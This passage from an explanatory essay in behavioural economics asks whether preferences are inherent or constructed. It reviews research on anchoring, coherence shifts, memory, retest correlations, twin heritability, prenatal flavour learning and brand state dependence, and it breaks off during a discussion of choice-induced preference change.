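*Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics*, a project description from MIT Media Lab, calls the underlying process "imprinting", in which preferences are malleable until a person makes a first decision and then become more precise and largely fixed. If so, past context formed the headphone shoppers' preferences, and moving the shoppers to another shop would not reveal this. The experiments could reveal it only because social security numbers, which differ by chance, gave people different past contexts.

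Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec went further in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* (2005), which describes three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. This challenges Simonson's expectation that experience would reveal inherent preferences, but it does not refute him, since he never claimed that people have a disposition towards everything.

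Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the anchoring effect at close to its original size. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the procedure with common goods and found only very weak effects, and they found none with lotteries that had two possible outcomes. They suggest that valuations of lotteries may be relatively stable because people are fairly familiar with risky choices about money. But they cite two earlier experiments, from 1989 and 1999, in which anchors affected how people valued gambles, so the evidence on lotteries is mixed too.

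In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) add more evidence against the robustness of some anchoring results and explain why a striking first finding deserves caution. The chance that such a finding is true depends on its statistical significance, but also on how likely the effect was beforehand, how likely the study was to detect a real effect and how many teams were looking for one. Suppose that one in ten of the effects researchers test is real, that a study detects a real effect 80% of the time, and that when there is no effect, it wrongly finds one 5% of the time. A first positive result then has a 64% chance of being true. An independent repeat raises that chance to 97% if it succeeds and lowers it to 27% if it fails.

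The evidence on anchoring is more mixed than this example suggests, since many later studies found weaker effects rather than none. Anchors reliably affect estimates of facts, and a replication project covering 36 samples and settings found even stronger effects than the original study. It remains unclear how much an obviously irrelevant number changes the price someone will pay for a familiar product. The $16 and $56 are poor guides to the size of that effect, and they don't show that most people's valuations began with a chance event.

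The argument about coherence depends less on the size of the effect. Sensible responses to price and quality show that a person can compare options, but not where the overall level of their valuation came from. It could have come from a lasting taste, an anchor or the first price they happened to see.

### The same shift at every decision

A third source of regularity is a temporary change that people make each time they decide. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, asked 28 undergraduates to imagine they were about to graduate and waiting to hear about marketing jobs. The students rated the desirability of various job features from −5 to +5. They also weighted salary, holiday, commute and type of office from 0 to 8.

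The students then received two imaginary offers. Splendor offered a private office and an 18-minute commute, but little holiday and a salary $600 below the industry average of $40,000. Bonnie's Best offered more holiday and a salary $800 above the average, but a cubicle and a 35-minute commute. After choosing, the students rated the same features again. A week later they learned that both companies had moved out of state, and they filled in the first questionnaire again.

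By the time participants chose, the features of the offer they preferred had become more attractive to them and those of the other offer less so. On a composite of the eight desirability ratings, the average lean towards the chosen offer rose from 0.41 to 0.95. A week later it was 0.10, not significantly different from where it started. Simon and colleagues call these changes coherence shifts and think they help people choose with confidence when the options are closely matched. Earlier experiments had shown that most of the shift happens before the decision, so it is not just a way of justifying the choice afterwards. The general finding that ratings of two options move further apart after a choice between them is highly robust, according to Lee and Holyoak (2024).

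In a second experiment, 82 students chose between two pairs of offers and gave their final ratings 10 to 15 minutes later. By then, the ratings in three of the four groups of choosers had returned to about their original level. But the group that had chosen Bonnie's Best still leaned towards it by 1.19, compared with 0.31 at the start. Simon and colleagues had no clear explanation, but wondered whether accepting a cubicle and a long commute for a higher salary had made these students unusually self-conscious.

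*The Elasticity of Preferences* (Simon and Spiller, 2016) reports that participants returned after six to eight weeks to repeat the same task. Their preferences had gone back to near their original levels, and then shifted again to support the second choice, whichever option that was. The same thing happened when participants chose freely and in a study where the researchers made one option more favourable.

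The same decision task can strengthen weak preferences each time people do it. An observer who measured preferences only during those decisions would see many people choose the same job twice and report strong support for it both times. He would naturally infer that their preferences had been strong throughout the interval, even though they had been much weaker between the decisions.

How strongly people say they prefer something may also be a poor guide to whether they will choose the same way again. Someone with a slight resting preference for Splendor might choose it 60% of the time. If she chooses twice and the choices are otherwise independent, they will match only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). But if her ratings shift to support whatever she is about to choose, she could sound equally convinced both times.

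These experiments also support the view that preferences are inherent. The students' preferences returned to their earlier levels after shifting, which implies that they had underlying preferences to return to. Their choices also generally agreed with the slight leanings they had shown before seeing any offers, and Simon and colleagues describe the shifts as amplifying existing preferences, not reversing them. This would be hard to explain if the students had no prior view about commuting or salaries. The direction of their preferences seems to have come from a disposition, and much of the strength from making the decision.

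The resting level also depends on context. The first and last questionnaires used the same wording, while the one at the decision named the companies. One question, for example, was about a cubicle "at Bonnie's Best", and a student might have rated the cubicle higher because she was thinking of the salary that came with it. Simon and colleagues doubt that this could explain why all the features moved in the predicted direction. But the ratings could still have returned towards their first level partly because students were answering the same questionnaire again. Asking about the same features in several ways after the delay would help to separate this effect from a lasting taste.

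The weights the students gave to the four aspects of the job are another reason for caution. Before the offers, the average weight was 5.7 both for the aspects on which their eventual choice was better and for those on which it was worse. When they chose, the averages were 5.9 and 4.57, a gap of 1.33. A week later they were 5.16 and 4.75, so about 30% of the gap remained. With 28 students, the remaining gap may be noise, but it is some evidence against the conclusion that the effect had entirely gone.

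Simon and colleagues accept that constructed preferences can last. They expect people to learn something lasting from unfamiliar decisions, such as a new parent's first comparison of pushchairs. People may also rebuild their preferences when a past decision comes up again, as when someone who regrets buying a car reconsiders the purchase at every visit to the petrol pump. The students had little reason to think about their job offers again, because the jobs were imaginary and had no consequences, and in the story the companies had left.

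### Remembering what one said before

A person can also give consistent answers because she remembers her last one. Suppose she has no lasting preference between A and B. Each time someone asks, there is a 60% chance that she recalls her last answer and repeats it, and otherwise she picks at random. Two successive answers will match 80% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), so a researcher who interviewed her twice might conclude that her preference was fairly stable. Answers five interviews apart would match only 54% of the time, because she would probably have picked at random at least once since the first of them.

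A person might repeat an earlier answer because she wants to appear consistent, because recalling it is easier than working out a new one, or because she takes it as evidence of what she likes. Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory* (2006), give memory a larger role. In their view, people assemble a preference from what they can retrieve from memory, including past experiences, attitudes and earlier preferences, rather than building it from nothing each time or looking up a fixed one.

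On their account, people search their memory with a series of questions, usually without noticing. Someone choosing one CD out of three starts by looking for things to like, while someone rejecting one starts by looking for faults. The first things that come to mind make competing thoughts harder to recall. Stephen Hoch showed this in the 1980s by asking people for reasons to buy a product and reasons not to. Everyone gave both, but those who gave the reasons for buying first were more likely to predict that they would buy it.

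People can make steady choices even if they forget every earlier answer, because the same task leads them to search memory in the same order. The same considerations then come up first, and the result is similar. The order may change if a person switches from buying to selling. In Weber and Johnson's example, a house's owner thinks first of its good features when naming a price, while a buyer may start with its drawbacks. A person's selling prices may therefore stay steady partly because the person was always selling.

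Retrieval can also change what people remember later. Weber and Johnson cite research in which asking people once whether they intended to buy a personal computer raised purchases by about a third over the following months. They argue that a conscious wish to be consistent cannot explain such effects, because people typically don't remember being asked. Some of the buyers may have just bought a computer sooner than they otherwise would have, without acquiring a new liking for one. Still, in a study of stability, the first interview may help produce the answers in the second.

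Weber and Johnson do not deny that motives matter, but they try to see how much they can explain without them. A wish to be consistent and an unconscious change in memory could therefore operate together, and a researcher could not tell from two matching answers which was at work.

In *Preference stability and memory* (2011), Aldrovandi and Heussen accept that memory influences choice but argue that it cannot make preferences stable, because memories are malleable. In one experiment, researchers misled people about what they had picked, and people then justified choices they had never made. In another, doctors extended a colonoscopy by about two minutes, which were uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. Patients remembered the longer procedure as less painful overall and were more likely to follow later screening recommendations.

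Memory is an inaccurate record of past experience and past choices, but it can still produce consistent behaviour. Aldrovandi and Heussen cite evidence that people attribute good features to an option they chose, whether or not it had them, which should make them more likely to choose it again. Aldrovandi and Heussen also report that when people had to reproduce the size of an apple they had just seen, the average size of apples influenced their answers. If people fill gaps in their memory of their own preferences in the same way, using a general idea of what similar people prefer, their answers will become more uniform over time.

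They also found that participants' willingness to take financial risks was stable within a domain, such as gambles to win or investments and mortgages, but not across domains. Aldrovandi and Heussen take this as evidence of instability. It also fits Weber and Johnson's account quite well, since we would expect the same pattern if each type of question called up its own set of memories. A researcher who asked only about mortgages would have found stable preferences.

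People may not be able to tell by introspection which of these has happened. Sela and Simonson (2025), in *The feeling of preference*, propose that the sense of having a preference can make people more likely to express one, and that this sense does not merely reflect how strong or accessible an underlying preference is. A person who answers easily because she gave the same answer last month could take that ease as a sign that she has always felt this way. Asking her whether she has always liked something would then be a poor way to tell a remembered answer from a lasting taste.

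## What do correlations over years and twin studies show?

People are poor judges of whether they have always liked something, so researchers often ask the same people the same question at two dates and calculate the correlation between their answers, called the *retest correlation*. It is 0 if the first answers don't help predict the second, and 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else. It would therefore still be 1 if everyone became more cautious by the same amount.

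A high correlation over ten years can be good evidence for an inherent preference, because moods, interviewers and the news will all have changed in the meantime, but how good it is depends on what stayed the same.

### Splitting a correlation into parts

In *The trait-state-error model for multiwave data* (1995), the psychologists David Kenny and Alex Zautra divided the differences between people's answers into a part that never changes, a part that drifts slowly and a momentary part that is gone by the next interview. Nestler, Robitzsch and Lüdtke describe a model with the same three parts in *Fitting single- and multiple-indicator STARTS models as dynamic structural equation models* (2025). The drifting part carries over from year to year, like Lena's disposition. The momentary part includes moods, misread questions and anything else specific to that day.

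Let T be the constant part's share of the variation between people, A the drifting part's share, and a the yearly carry-over. The correlation between answers k years apart is then

r(k) = T + A·a^k

Momentary influences do not appear in the formula because two different days do not share them. If T is 0.4, A is 0.4 and a is 0.8, momentary influences account for the remaining 0.2. The correlation after one year is 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.72. After ten years it is 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.44, and it never falls below 0.4.

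A single retest cannot reveal these shares. Three imaginary panels could all have a correlation of 0.72 after one year and differ greatly later:

| Years between interviews | T = 0.4, A = 0.4 | Drift only (A = 0.9) | Constant only (T = 0.72) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.72 |

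In principle, four yearly interviews are enough to work out the shares. In the first panel, the correlations at one, two and three years are 0.720, 0.656 and 0.605. They fall by 0.064 and then by 0.051, and dividing the second fall by the first gives the carry-over of 0.8. In practice, small errors can ruin the calculation. If sampling error lowered the three-year correlation to 0.590, which would not be surprising with a few hundred people, the second fall would be 0.066 and the carry-over would be 1.03, which is impossible for a part that fades. In *Empirical and Conceptual Problems With Longitudinal Trait-State Models* (2005), Cole, Martin and Steiger found in simulations that Kenny and Zautra's model tends to produce improper solutions when the sample is too small or there are too few waves of interviews.

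Even perfect estimates would not show that the constant part belongs to the person. Suppose nobody in a city has a lasting preference between A and B, but half the residents use a shop that pushes them towards A and the other half use one that pushes them equally hard towards B. Scored as +1 and −1, the two pushes have a variance of 1. If momentary influences add a variance of 1.5, the retest correlation is 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4 after one year, ten years or thirty, and the model assigns all of it to T.

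The drifting part is just as ambiguous. If a fifth of the residents picked one of the two shops afresh at random each year, the correlation would be 0.4 × 0.8^k, and the model would report a slowly changing trait in people who have no preference at all. (If everyone used the same shop, its influence would not raise the correlation, because it would push everyone's score in the same direction.)

People and their environments can also keep each other stable. In *Patterns of Continuity* (2005), the psychologists Chris Fraley and Brent Roberts modelled stability as the joint result of chance events, constant influences and transactions, in which people affect the environments that affect them. For example, a cautious man may take a secure job, and the job may keep him cautious.

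An invented example illustrates how strong this can be. Each year, the man's caution is 80% of its previous level plus 20% of his job's previous level. The job's level is likewise 80% of its own previous level plus 20% of his, because he picks safer tasks and employers. He starts one point more cautious than average, in an average job. Without further outside influences, his caution falls to 0.8, 0.68 and 0.61 points above average over three years, then levels off at 0.5. If the job had stayed average, his caution would have returned to average too. A researcher would see a permanent difference between this man and other people, but attributing all of it to either him or the job would be misleading.

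### Evidence on risk and patience

The largest body of retest evidence concerns willingness to take risks. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Some measures asked about attitudes to risk, and others asked how often people did risky things such as smoking or gambling. The rest were behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that might burst. Nearly all of these tasks paid real money.

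Six months later, 109 of the participants completed all the measures again. The retest correlations averaged 0.68 for the attitude questionnaires, 0.65 for the reports of risky behaviour and 0.46 for the tasks. Frey and colleagues also calculated a general factor from what the measures had in common, and its retest correlation was 0.85.

The correlation of 0.85 is better evidence for a disposition than a high correlation on a single question would be, because the factor draws on many differently worded questions, so remembering one answer would not produce it. But the factor explained little or none of the variation in the tasks, and six months is short enough for most people's jobs, friends and habits to have stayed the same.

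Meier and Sprenger (2015), in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, measured patience at a centre in Roxbury, Boston, that helped people on low and moderate incomes with their tax returns. In 2007 and again in 2008, visitors made 22 choices between a smaller sum soon and $50 later. The smaller sum ranged from $14 to $49, and the wait was one month or six. One visitor in ten, chosen by raffle, received the sum they had picked in one of their choices.

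The group's overall pattern of choices was indistinguishable between the two years. That does not show that individuals were stable, because most of the roughly 1,400 people in the analysis took part only once. The evidence about individuals comes mainly from 203 people who returned and gave orderly answers in both years. Their choices one year apart had a correlation of about 0.5. For half of them, the monthly discount factor changed by no more than 0.025, which means the amount they would accept now in place of $50 in a month changed by at most $1.25.

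Meier and Sprenger also used tax records to check whose income, employment or family had changed. People whose choices shifted were no more likely to have had such changes, and the researchers suggest that the instability may be due to error. This counts against the idea that these circumstances drive year-to-year changes in patience, but it does not rule out a lasting effect of circumstances that hardly changed. The people who came back had returned to the same centre, for the same reason, in the same season, and filled in the same form. If that setting affected some people's answers differently from others', it would have raised the correlation.

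For longer intervals, the best source is Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, who combined 358 measures of risk preference from 33 long-running panels with 579,114 respondents. They calculated 74,264 retest correlations over intervals of up to 20 years and fitted a curve that separates reliable variation from momentary variation. It is Kenny and Zautra's curve in another notation:

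r(k) = reliability × [(1 − change) + change × stability^k]

Here reliability is T + A, change is the share of the reliable variation that drifts, and stability is the yearly carry-over. In the earlier example, reliability would be 0.8, change 0.5 and stability 0.8.

Estimated reliability was 0.61 for questions about people's willingness to take risks, 0.60 for questions about how often they took risks, and only 0.25 for behavioural tasks. The reliable part of all three measures showed both some drift and some long-term stability. The tasks therefore have low retest correlations mainly because much of what they measure is momentary, not because people's underlying attitudes to lotteries change especially fast.

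Reliability varied widely around these averages. It was 0.91 for reports of smoking and 0.18 for reports of ethically risky behaviour. The high figure for smoking is hard to interpret because nicotine is addictive, so past smoking causes later smoking. Bagaïni and colleagues also note that answers to questions about behaviour reflect opportunity as well as appetite for risk. Someone who owns a car has more chances to drive dangerously, and people often own cars for decades, so the formula would count this part of their environment in T.

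The stability of people's stated willingness to take risks peaked in middle age. This could be because the disposition takes years to settle. But many middle-aged people have also stopped changing schools, jobs and partners and have not yet retired, so we would expect the same peak if stability came from more settled surroundings.

### Why questionnaires and tasks disagree

Frey and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.06 between the attitude questionnaires and the tasks, so people who said they liked risk barely tended to take more of it in the tasks. If both measured the same disposition with different amounts of noise, the correlation should be higher. A standard correction for noise divides it by the square root of the product of the two retest correlations. Using their average retest correlations, this gives 0.06/√(0.68 × 0.46), or about 0.11. Across the panels that Bagaïni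 and colleagues studied, the reliability of the measures explained less than 1% of the variation in how well they agreed with one another.

Frey and colleagues suggest that people construct their preferences during the tasks. Each task has its own instructions, format and cues, which may lead people to think about different things. A balloon that gets bigger with each pump brings different things to mind than a table of percentages. As this explanation would predict, the tasks correlated weakly with one another, at 0.08 on average.

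Questionnaire answers may be more stable because people answer by recalling typical episodes from their lives. Someone who says she generally avoids risks is summarising years of experience, so one unusual day makes little difference. If the same episodes come to mind each time, she will also give similar answers to differently worded questions. Her stable answer could be constructed from memory each time, as in Weber and Johnson's account.

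Frey and colleagues cite evidence that questionnaires measure more than a fixed self-image. In research on impulsivity, people's descriptions of themselves correlated at about 0.5 with other people's descriptions of them. The figure for behavioural tasks was about 0.1. Friends and relatives evidently see something that the questionnaires also measure. But they see it in the person's usual surroundings, so their agreement does not show that the person would behave the same way elsewhere.

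The gap also has more mundane causes. Tasks depend on numeracy and on understanding unfamiliar rules, and the sums may be too small for people to care much. *Can We Infer Inter-Individual Differences in Risk-Taking From Behavioral Tasks?* reports that fitting a detailed model of decision-making to people's choices did not improve the agreement between tasks. But some tasks do give stable results. *Measuring time and risk preferences* describes two choice tasks that were highly reliable and found individuals "remarkably stable over time". The results matched people's financial decisions well but were largely unrelated to their decisions in other areas. A low correlation for one task may therefore be better evidence about that task than about whether people have attitudes to risk.

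### Inconsistent answers from stable preferences

Momentary variation in the tasks does not show that people have no lasting preference there, though a defender of construction might take it that way. Suppose everyone in a group has the same fixed preference as Ruth and picks A 73% of the time. The retest correlation across the group will be zero, because these people do not differ in any lasting way.

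Noise can also produce the preference reversals that first motivated the constructive view. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) model someone who has one stable value for a gamble but expresses it with different amounts of noise when choosing and when naming a price.

Suppose a gamble is always worth $16 to her and the alternative is a certain $14. When she chooses, her sense of the gamble's worth varies around $16 with a standard deviation of $4. When she names a price, the standard deviation is $1. If the errors follow a normal distribution, she will choose the certain $14 about 31% of the time but price the gamble below $14 about 2% of the time. If the two errors are independent, she will choose the $14 yet price the gamble above $14 in about 30% of cases, and choose the gamble yet price it below $14 in less than 2%.

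Lichtenstein and Slovic had argued that careless players would contradict themselves in both directions. The example shows that this is true only if choosing and pricing are about equally noisy, and O'Donoghue and colleagues see no reason to assume they are.

They propose a less strict test. If errors are as likely to go up as down, someone who really prefers the safer option should favour it more than half the time by both methods. With further assumptions about how preferences and noise vary between people, the same is true of a group. The two percentages can then differ, as long as both are on the same side of 50%.

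O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this test to 323 earlier experiments. The two percentages were on opposite sides in 45% of them, but the violation was too large to attribute to chance in only 20%. Most of the literature on preference reversals is therefore compatible with stable preferences, at least when the data consist of two percentages for a group.

The casino study passes the same test. Over all the favourable pairs, players chose the P bet 47% of the time and gave it the higher price at most 14% of the time, and both figures are below 50%. Noise alone could explain the gap, but if responses follow normal distributions around a common average, they would have to be more than ten times as spread out in the choices as in the prices. The choices would then be close to coin tosses, and I would not call that a natural explanation for players who were gambling their own money.

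Richer data give less support to stable preferences. Two recent studies had recorded choices and valuations from the same people, and O'Donoghue and colleagues used these to estimate the average preference under each method. Assuming normal distributions, they rejected equal averages in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. People looked more cautious when choosing than when pricing in roughly half of the groups, and less cautious in the other half. The direction depended partly on the kind of gamble, as one would expect if the task affects the preference. The results could also mean that the distributions are not normal, since the test cannot separate the two explanations.

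Consistency also varies with the setting. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the behaviour of 1,055 Chinese shoppers in an experiment with two years of their supermarket purchases. In each of the experiment's 22 rounds, shoppers divided 100 tokens between two accounts, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. The exchange rates from tokens to cash changed from round to round. The supermarket data covered monthly purchases of meat and vegetables as prices changed.

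The researchers looked for contradictions in both sets of choices. A person contradicts herself if she buys one basket when she could have afforded another, then later buys the second when the first is cheaper. A common score measures how far an analyst would have to shrink a person's budgets to remove all such contradictions, with 1 meaning there are none. The average was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but people's scores in one setting were uncorrelated with their scores in the other.

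Within the supermarket, scores from different years correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19. In a separate experiment with 302 shoppers, scores on three tasks correlated at 0.25 to 0.41. A person's inconsistency in one setting is therefore weak evidence that she lacks settled preferences in general. Some of the disagreement between scores may come from measurement, because Chen and colleagues had to calculate each shopper's monthly prices by averaging over many different items.

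A stable taste can also look unstable in the supermarket data. The shoppers leaned more towards vegetables in spring, and Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because most vegetables are freshest then. A shopper with an unchanging love of fresh vegetables would buy more every spring, and an analyst who ignored freshness would conclude that her preferences had shifted.

### What twins add

Retest correlations cannot separate a person's influence on their preferences from that of a lasting environment, so some researchers study twins. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar environments, any extra resemblance between identical twins should be genetic.

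A formula named after the geneticist Douglas Falconer turns this into a number. Let h² be *heritability*, the share of the variation between people that goes with genetic differences, and c² the share that goes with the environment twins have in common. The correlation between identical twins is then h² + c², and the correlation between fraternal twins is ½h² + c². Subtracting one from the other and doubling the result gives

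h² = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal)

If the correlations are 0.40 and 0.25, heritability is 2 × 0.15 = 0.30. The shared environment accounts for 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10. The remaining 0.60 covers everything that makes identical twins differ, including separate experiences and momentary noise.

The formula depends on the equal-environments assumption that identical twins do not have more similar surroundings than fraternal twins in ways that affect the preference. Suppose that parents and friends treat identical twins more alike, and that this adds 0.05 to their correlation. Without this effect, the correlation would be 0.35. Because the formula doubles any such error, heritability would be 0.20 instead of 0.30.

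In *Genetic Variation in Preferences for Giving and Risk Taking* (2009), David Cesarini and colleagues applied the twin method to experiments in which Swedish twins made decisions about risk and giving money away. They estimated that genetic differences explained about 20% of the variation between people. Since such tasks are noisy, the genetic share of the lasting variation is probably larger. For example, if half the variation were momentary, genetic differences would explain about 40% of the lasting half.

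Simonson and Sela applied the twin method to consumer choices in an exploratory study, *On the Heritability of Consumer Decision Making* (2011). They found evidence of heritable influences on liking for particular things, including chocolate, mustard, jazz and science fiction films. They found similar evidence for general tendencies, such as choosing a sure gain over a gamble or a compromise option over more extreme ones.

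The result for jazz seems to favour Simonson's view that people have dispositions towards things before they meet them. People could inherit something that makes them respond to jazz, though probably not genes for jazz itself. The result for compromise options is harder to interpret, because a habit of avoiding extremes makes choices depend on the range of options offered. In Tversky and Simonson's formula, someone with that habit may have inherited a larger θ, the weight on context, rather than a larger v for any product. A heritable tendency can therefore make a person's choices depend more on context.

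A taste can also be heritable even though context helped form it. Suppose that genes influence only how much people enjoy going out at night. People who go out a lot hear jazz in bars and come to like it, while those who stay home never do. Identical twins will be similar in how often they go out, and therefore in how much they like jazz. Falconer's formula will count this similarity as heritability, although people acquired the taste through exposure and would not have acquired it in a town without jazz bars. Geneticists call this link between people's genes and their surroundings gene–environment correlation. The cautious man who stays in his secure job is another example.

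Heritability also depends on how much environments vary. If genetic differences contribute 3 units of variation and everything else contributes 7, heritability is 30%. If people's surroundings became more alike and the 7 fell to 3.5, heritability would rise to about 46% without any change in anyone's genes. Heritability could therefore be high because everyone in the population has met similar contexts, and it would not predict what would happen in new ones.

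### Tastes formed before birth

Infants encounter flavours before their first solid food, because some flavours from a mother's diet pass into the amniotic fluid and breast milk. A preference found in infants may therefore be learned rather than inherent, even though they have had little time to learn.

Julie Mennella, Coren Jagnow and Gary Beauchamp tested whether this matters in *Prenatal and Postnatal Flavor Learning by Human Infants* (2001). They randomly assigned pregnant women who planned to breastfeed to three groups. The first group drank carrot juice regularly for three weeks in the last trimester and water while breastfeeding. The second drank water in pregnancy and carrot juice during the first two months of breastfeeding. The third drank water in both periods.

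When the infants had started eating cereal but had not yet tasted carrot in food, the researchers filmed them eating cereal made with water on one day and with carrot juice on another. Infants who had been exposed to the flavour in the womb or through milk made fewer negative facial expressions when eating the carrot cereal than when eating the plain cereal. The control group showed no such difference. Mothers who had drunk carrot juice in pregnancy also thought their infants enjoyed the carrot cereal more.

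The mothers were randomly assigned to drink the juice or not, so inherited differences between families are an unlikely explanation. An observer who saw only the feeding sessions could easily have mistaken the infants' reactions for an inborn liking, even though some of the infants had been exposed to the flavour before birth through what their mothers drank. The study was small and tested a single flavour at weaning, so it does not show that these children still liked carrots years later.

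## Does an earlier choice change a preference or only reveal it?

Adults choose most of what they eat and buy, unlike the infants in the carrot study, who did not choose what they tasted in the womb. This makes the influence of the past harder to measure in adults. A shopper who bought a brand of margarine last week is more likely than other shoppers to buy it this week. Buying it may have changed her preference, or she may have preferred it all along.

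The economist James Heckman separated these two explanations in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981). *Heterogeneity* means that people already differed in lasting ways before the recorded choices. *State dependence* means that an earlier choice affects a later one, so an otherwise identical person who had not made it would now behave differently. Researchers who overlook heterogeneity may mistake it for an effect of the past, and Heckman calls this apparent effect spurious state dependence.

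One of his examples is unemployment. People who have been out of work are more likely to be out of work again. If unemployment itself causes this, a short job programme could have lasting benefits. If some people are just more prone to unemployment than others, the benefits should end with the programme.

### Two towns with the same sales

Suppose residents of two towns choose between two brands of margarine, A and B. In Ashby, half the residents buy A 80% of the time and the other half buy it 20% of the time, whatever they bought before. In Burley, everyone buys A 68% of the time if their last purchase was A, and 32% of the time if it was B.

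| Chance that a resident buys A | Ashby | Burley |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In any week | 50% | 50% |
| After buying A last week | 68% | 68% |
| After buying A two weeks ago | 68% | 56% |
| After buying A ten weeks in a row | 80% | 68% |
| After a giveaway week in which everyone took B | 50% | 32% |

A researcher with only two weeks of purchases could not tell the towns apart. In Ashby, someone who bought A last week probably belongs to the half that likes it, and this alone produces the 68%. Longer histories help. Heckman credits earlier research on accident-prone people with showing that separating the explanations requires individual histories.

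Even a long history of choices is not enough to tell whether earlier choices changed a preference if tastes can also drift for other reasons. Heckman illustrates this with people who draw red and black balls from their own urns and put each ball back. Ashby's residents have urns with different mixtures that never change. In Burley, drawing a ball changes the mixture for the next draw. But someone could instead replace some of the balls at random after each draw, regardless of the colour drawn. Past draws would then predict later ones less well as time passed, much as in Burley, although no draw affected the next. A shopper whose taste drifts for reasons unrelated to past choices would leave the same kind of record.

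Heckman studied the employment of married women with a model that allowed the differences between them to drift over time. Past work still made current work more likely among women beyond their childbearing years, but the effect was weak among younger wives. Methods that accounted poorly for the differences between women greatly overstated the effect of past work.

Heterogeneity need not be inborn, since Ashby's two groups may have grown up with different brands at home.

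### Loyalty to margarine

Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, looked for state dependence in households' purchases of margarine and refrigerated orange juice. Their model let tastes vary very flexibly between households, which reduced the risk of mistaking a difference in taste for state dependence. They also estimated the model again after shuffling the order of each household's purchases, which preserves how often the household buys each brand but removes any link between one purchase and the next. The state dependence disappeared, as it should if it came from the order of purchases and not from differences between households that the model had failed to capture.

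Shuffling would also remove any pattern caused by a drifting taste, so it cannot rule out Heckman's changing urn. Price cuts are more useful for ruling it out. If a regular buyer of A tries B because of a discount and keeps buying B after the price goes back up, a prior change in her taste is a less likely explanation. But she might keep buying B because searching for alternatives takes effort, or because she has learned that B is good. Dubé and colleagues concluded that their data were consistent with loyalty but not with search or learning.

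The record also starts after the household has already been buying. The first brand in the data depends on the household's tastes and on its earlier, unrecorded purchases. Heckman called this the initial conditions problem. In *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019) tested two common shortcuts. One treats the household's starting loyalty as unrelated to its tastes, so the model attributes to loyalty some purchases that were due to taste. The other assumes that the household starts with no loyalty, which causes the opposite error.

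One simulation covered 2,000 households making 30 shopping trips each. It set the average loyalty effect at 1, a value based on margarine purchases and enough to raise a 50% chance of buying a brand to 73%. The shortcut that ignores the link with taste gave an estimate of 3.04, and the one that assumes no starting loyalty gave 0.76. The errors are large partly because 45% of the simulated households never left their starting brand, so their choices give little evidence about why they stayed.

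The corrected method gave 1.07. It assumes that the market settled long ago, which lets researchers calculate how likely a household with given tastes is to start out loyal to each brand. This assumption is plausible for margarine but not for a new product. Simonov and colleagues, who include all three members of the 2010 team, applied the method to the original margarine data and concluded that the earlier study had underestimated loyalty by more than half.

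### What purchase records leave open

These estimates also rely on assumptions about the form of people's tastes. Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2024), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs*, drop most of those assumptions. They ask what each shopper would buy today if her last purchase had been A, and what she would buy if it had been B. Researchers can observe only one of these choices, because she made only one last purchase. Kong and colleagues prove that, without further restrictions, choice data are always compatible with the last purchase having no effect on today's choice (no state dependence).

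The range narrows with added restrictions, such as assuming that the mix of shoppers' responses stays the same over time. In the product categories Kong and colleagues studied, loyalty to the last brand then accounted for at least 10.8% and at most 72.2% of purchases. If the restrictions hold, past purchases do affect later ones, but the effect could be small or very large. Kong and colleagues also distinguish this habitual loyalty from the slower formation of brand tastes, which other researchers have studied in people who migrate.

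A more convincing test would make people switch brands for a reason unrelated to their tastes. Julia Levine and Stephan Seiler describe such a test in an article for VoxEU. If regular buyers of brand A had to buy brand B once and all stayed with it, only state dependence could explain their earlier loyalty to A. Taste would be the better explanation if they all went straight back.

Levine and Seiler (2022) approximated this test with hurricanes in *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*. People stock up on bottled water before a storm, and shops run out of some brands. They followed households through 14 hurricanes over 12 years. Many households tried brands they had not bought before, but returned to their earlier pattern of purchases immediately after the storm. Levine and Seiler could not reject the hypothesis of no state dependence. When they applied the usual method, which relies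 on price changes, to the same product category, they did find an effect.

Failing to detect an effect does not show that it is zero, and bottled water may inspire less attachment than margarine does. But different methods give different results even within the bottled water category, which is a reason to doubt the usual method, at least for water. The results may also differ because buying something changes a preference only if the buyer feels that she picked it. A shopper who takes the last available brand before a hurricane has hardly chosen it, while one who responds to a discount has. Experiments can test this explanation directly, because experimenters decide who gets to choose.

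### Rating, choosing and rating again

The standard laboratory test dates from 1956, when Jack Brehm asked people to rate household goods, choose between two of them, and rate the goods again. People tended to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected item lower. Psychologists call this growing gap the *spread*. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance. Choosing between two attractive items is uncomfortable because it means giving up the good points of one and accepting the faults of the other, and people reduce the discomfort by changing their opinion of the items. Kong and colleagues mention the same mechanism as a possible source of brand loyalty.

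Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that the spread can appear even if nobody's preferences change. A rating is an imprecise measure of how much someone likes an item, and the choice reveals something that the first rating missed.

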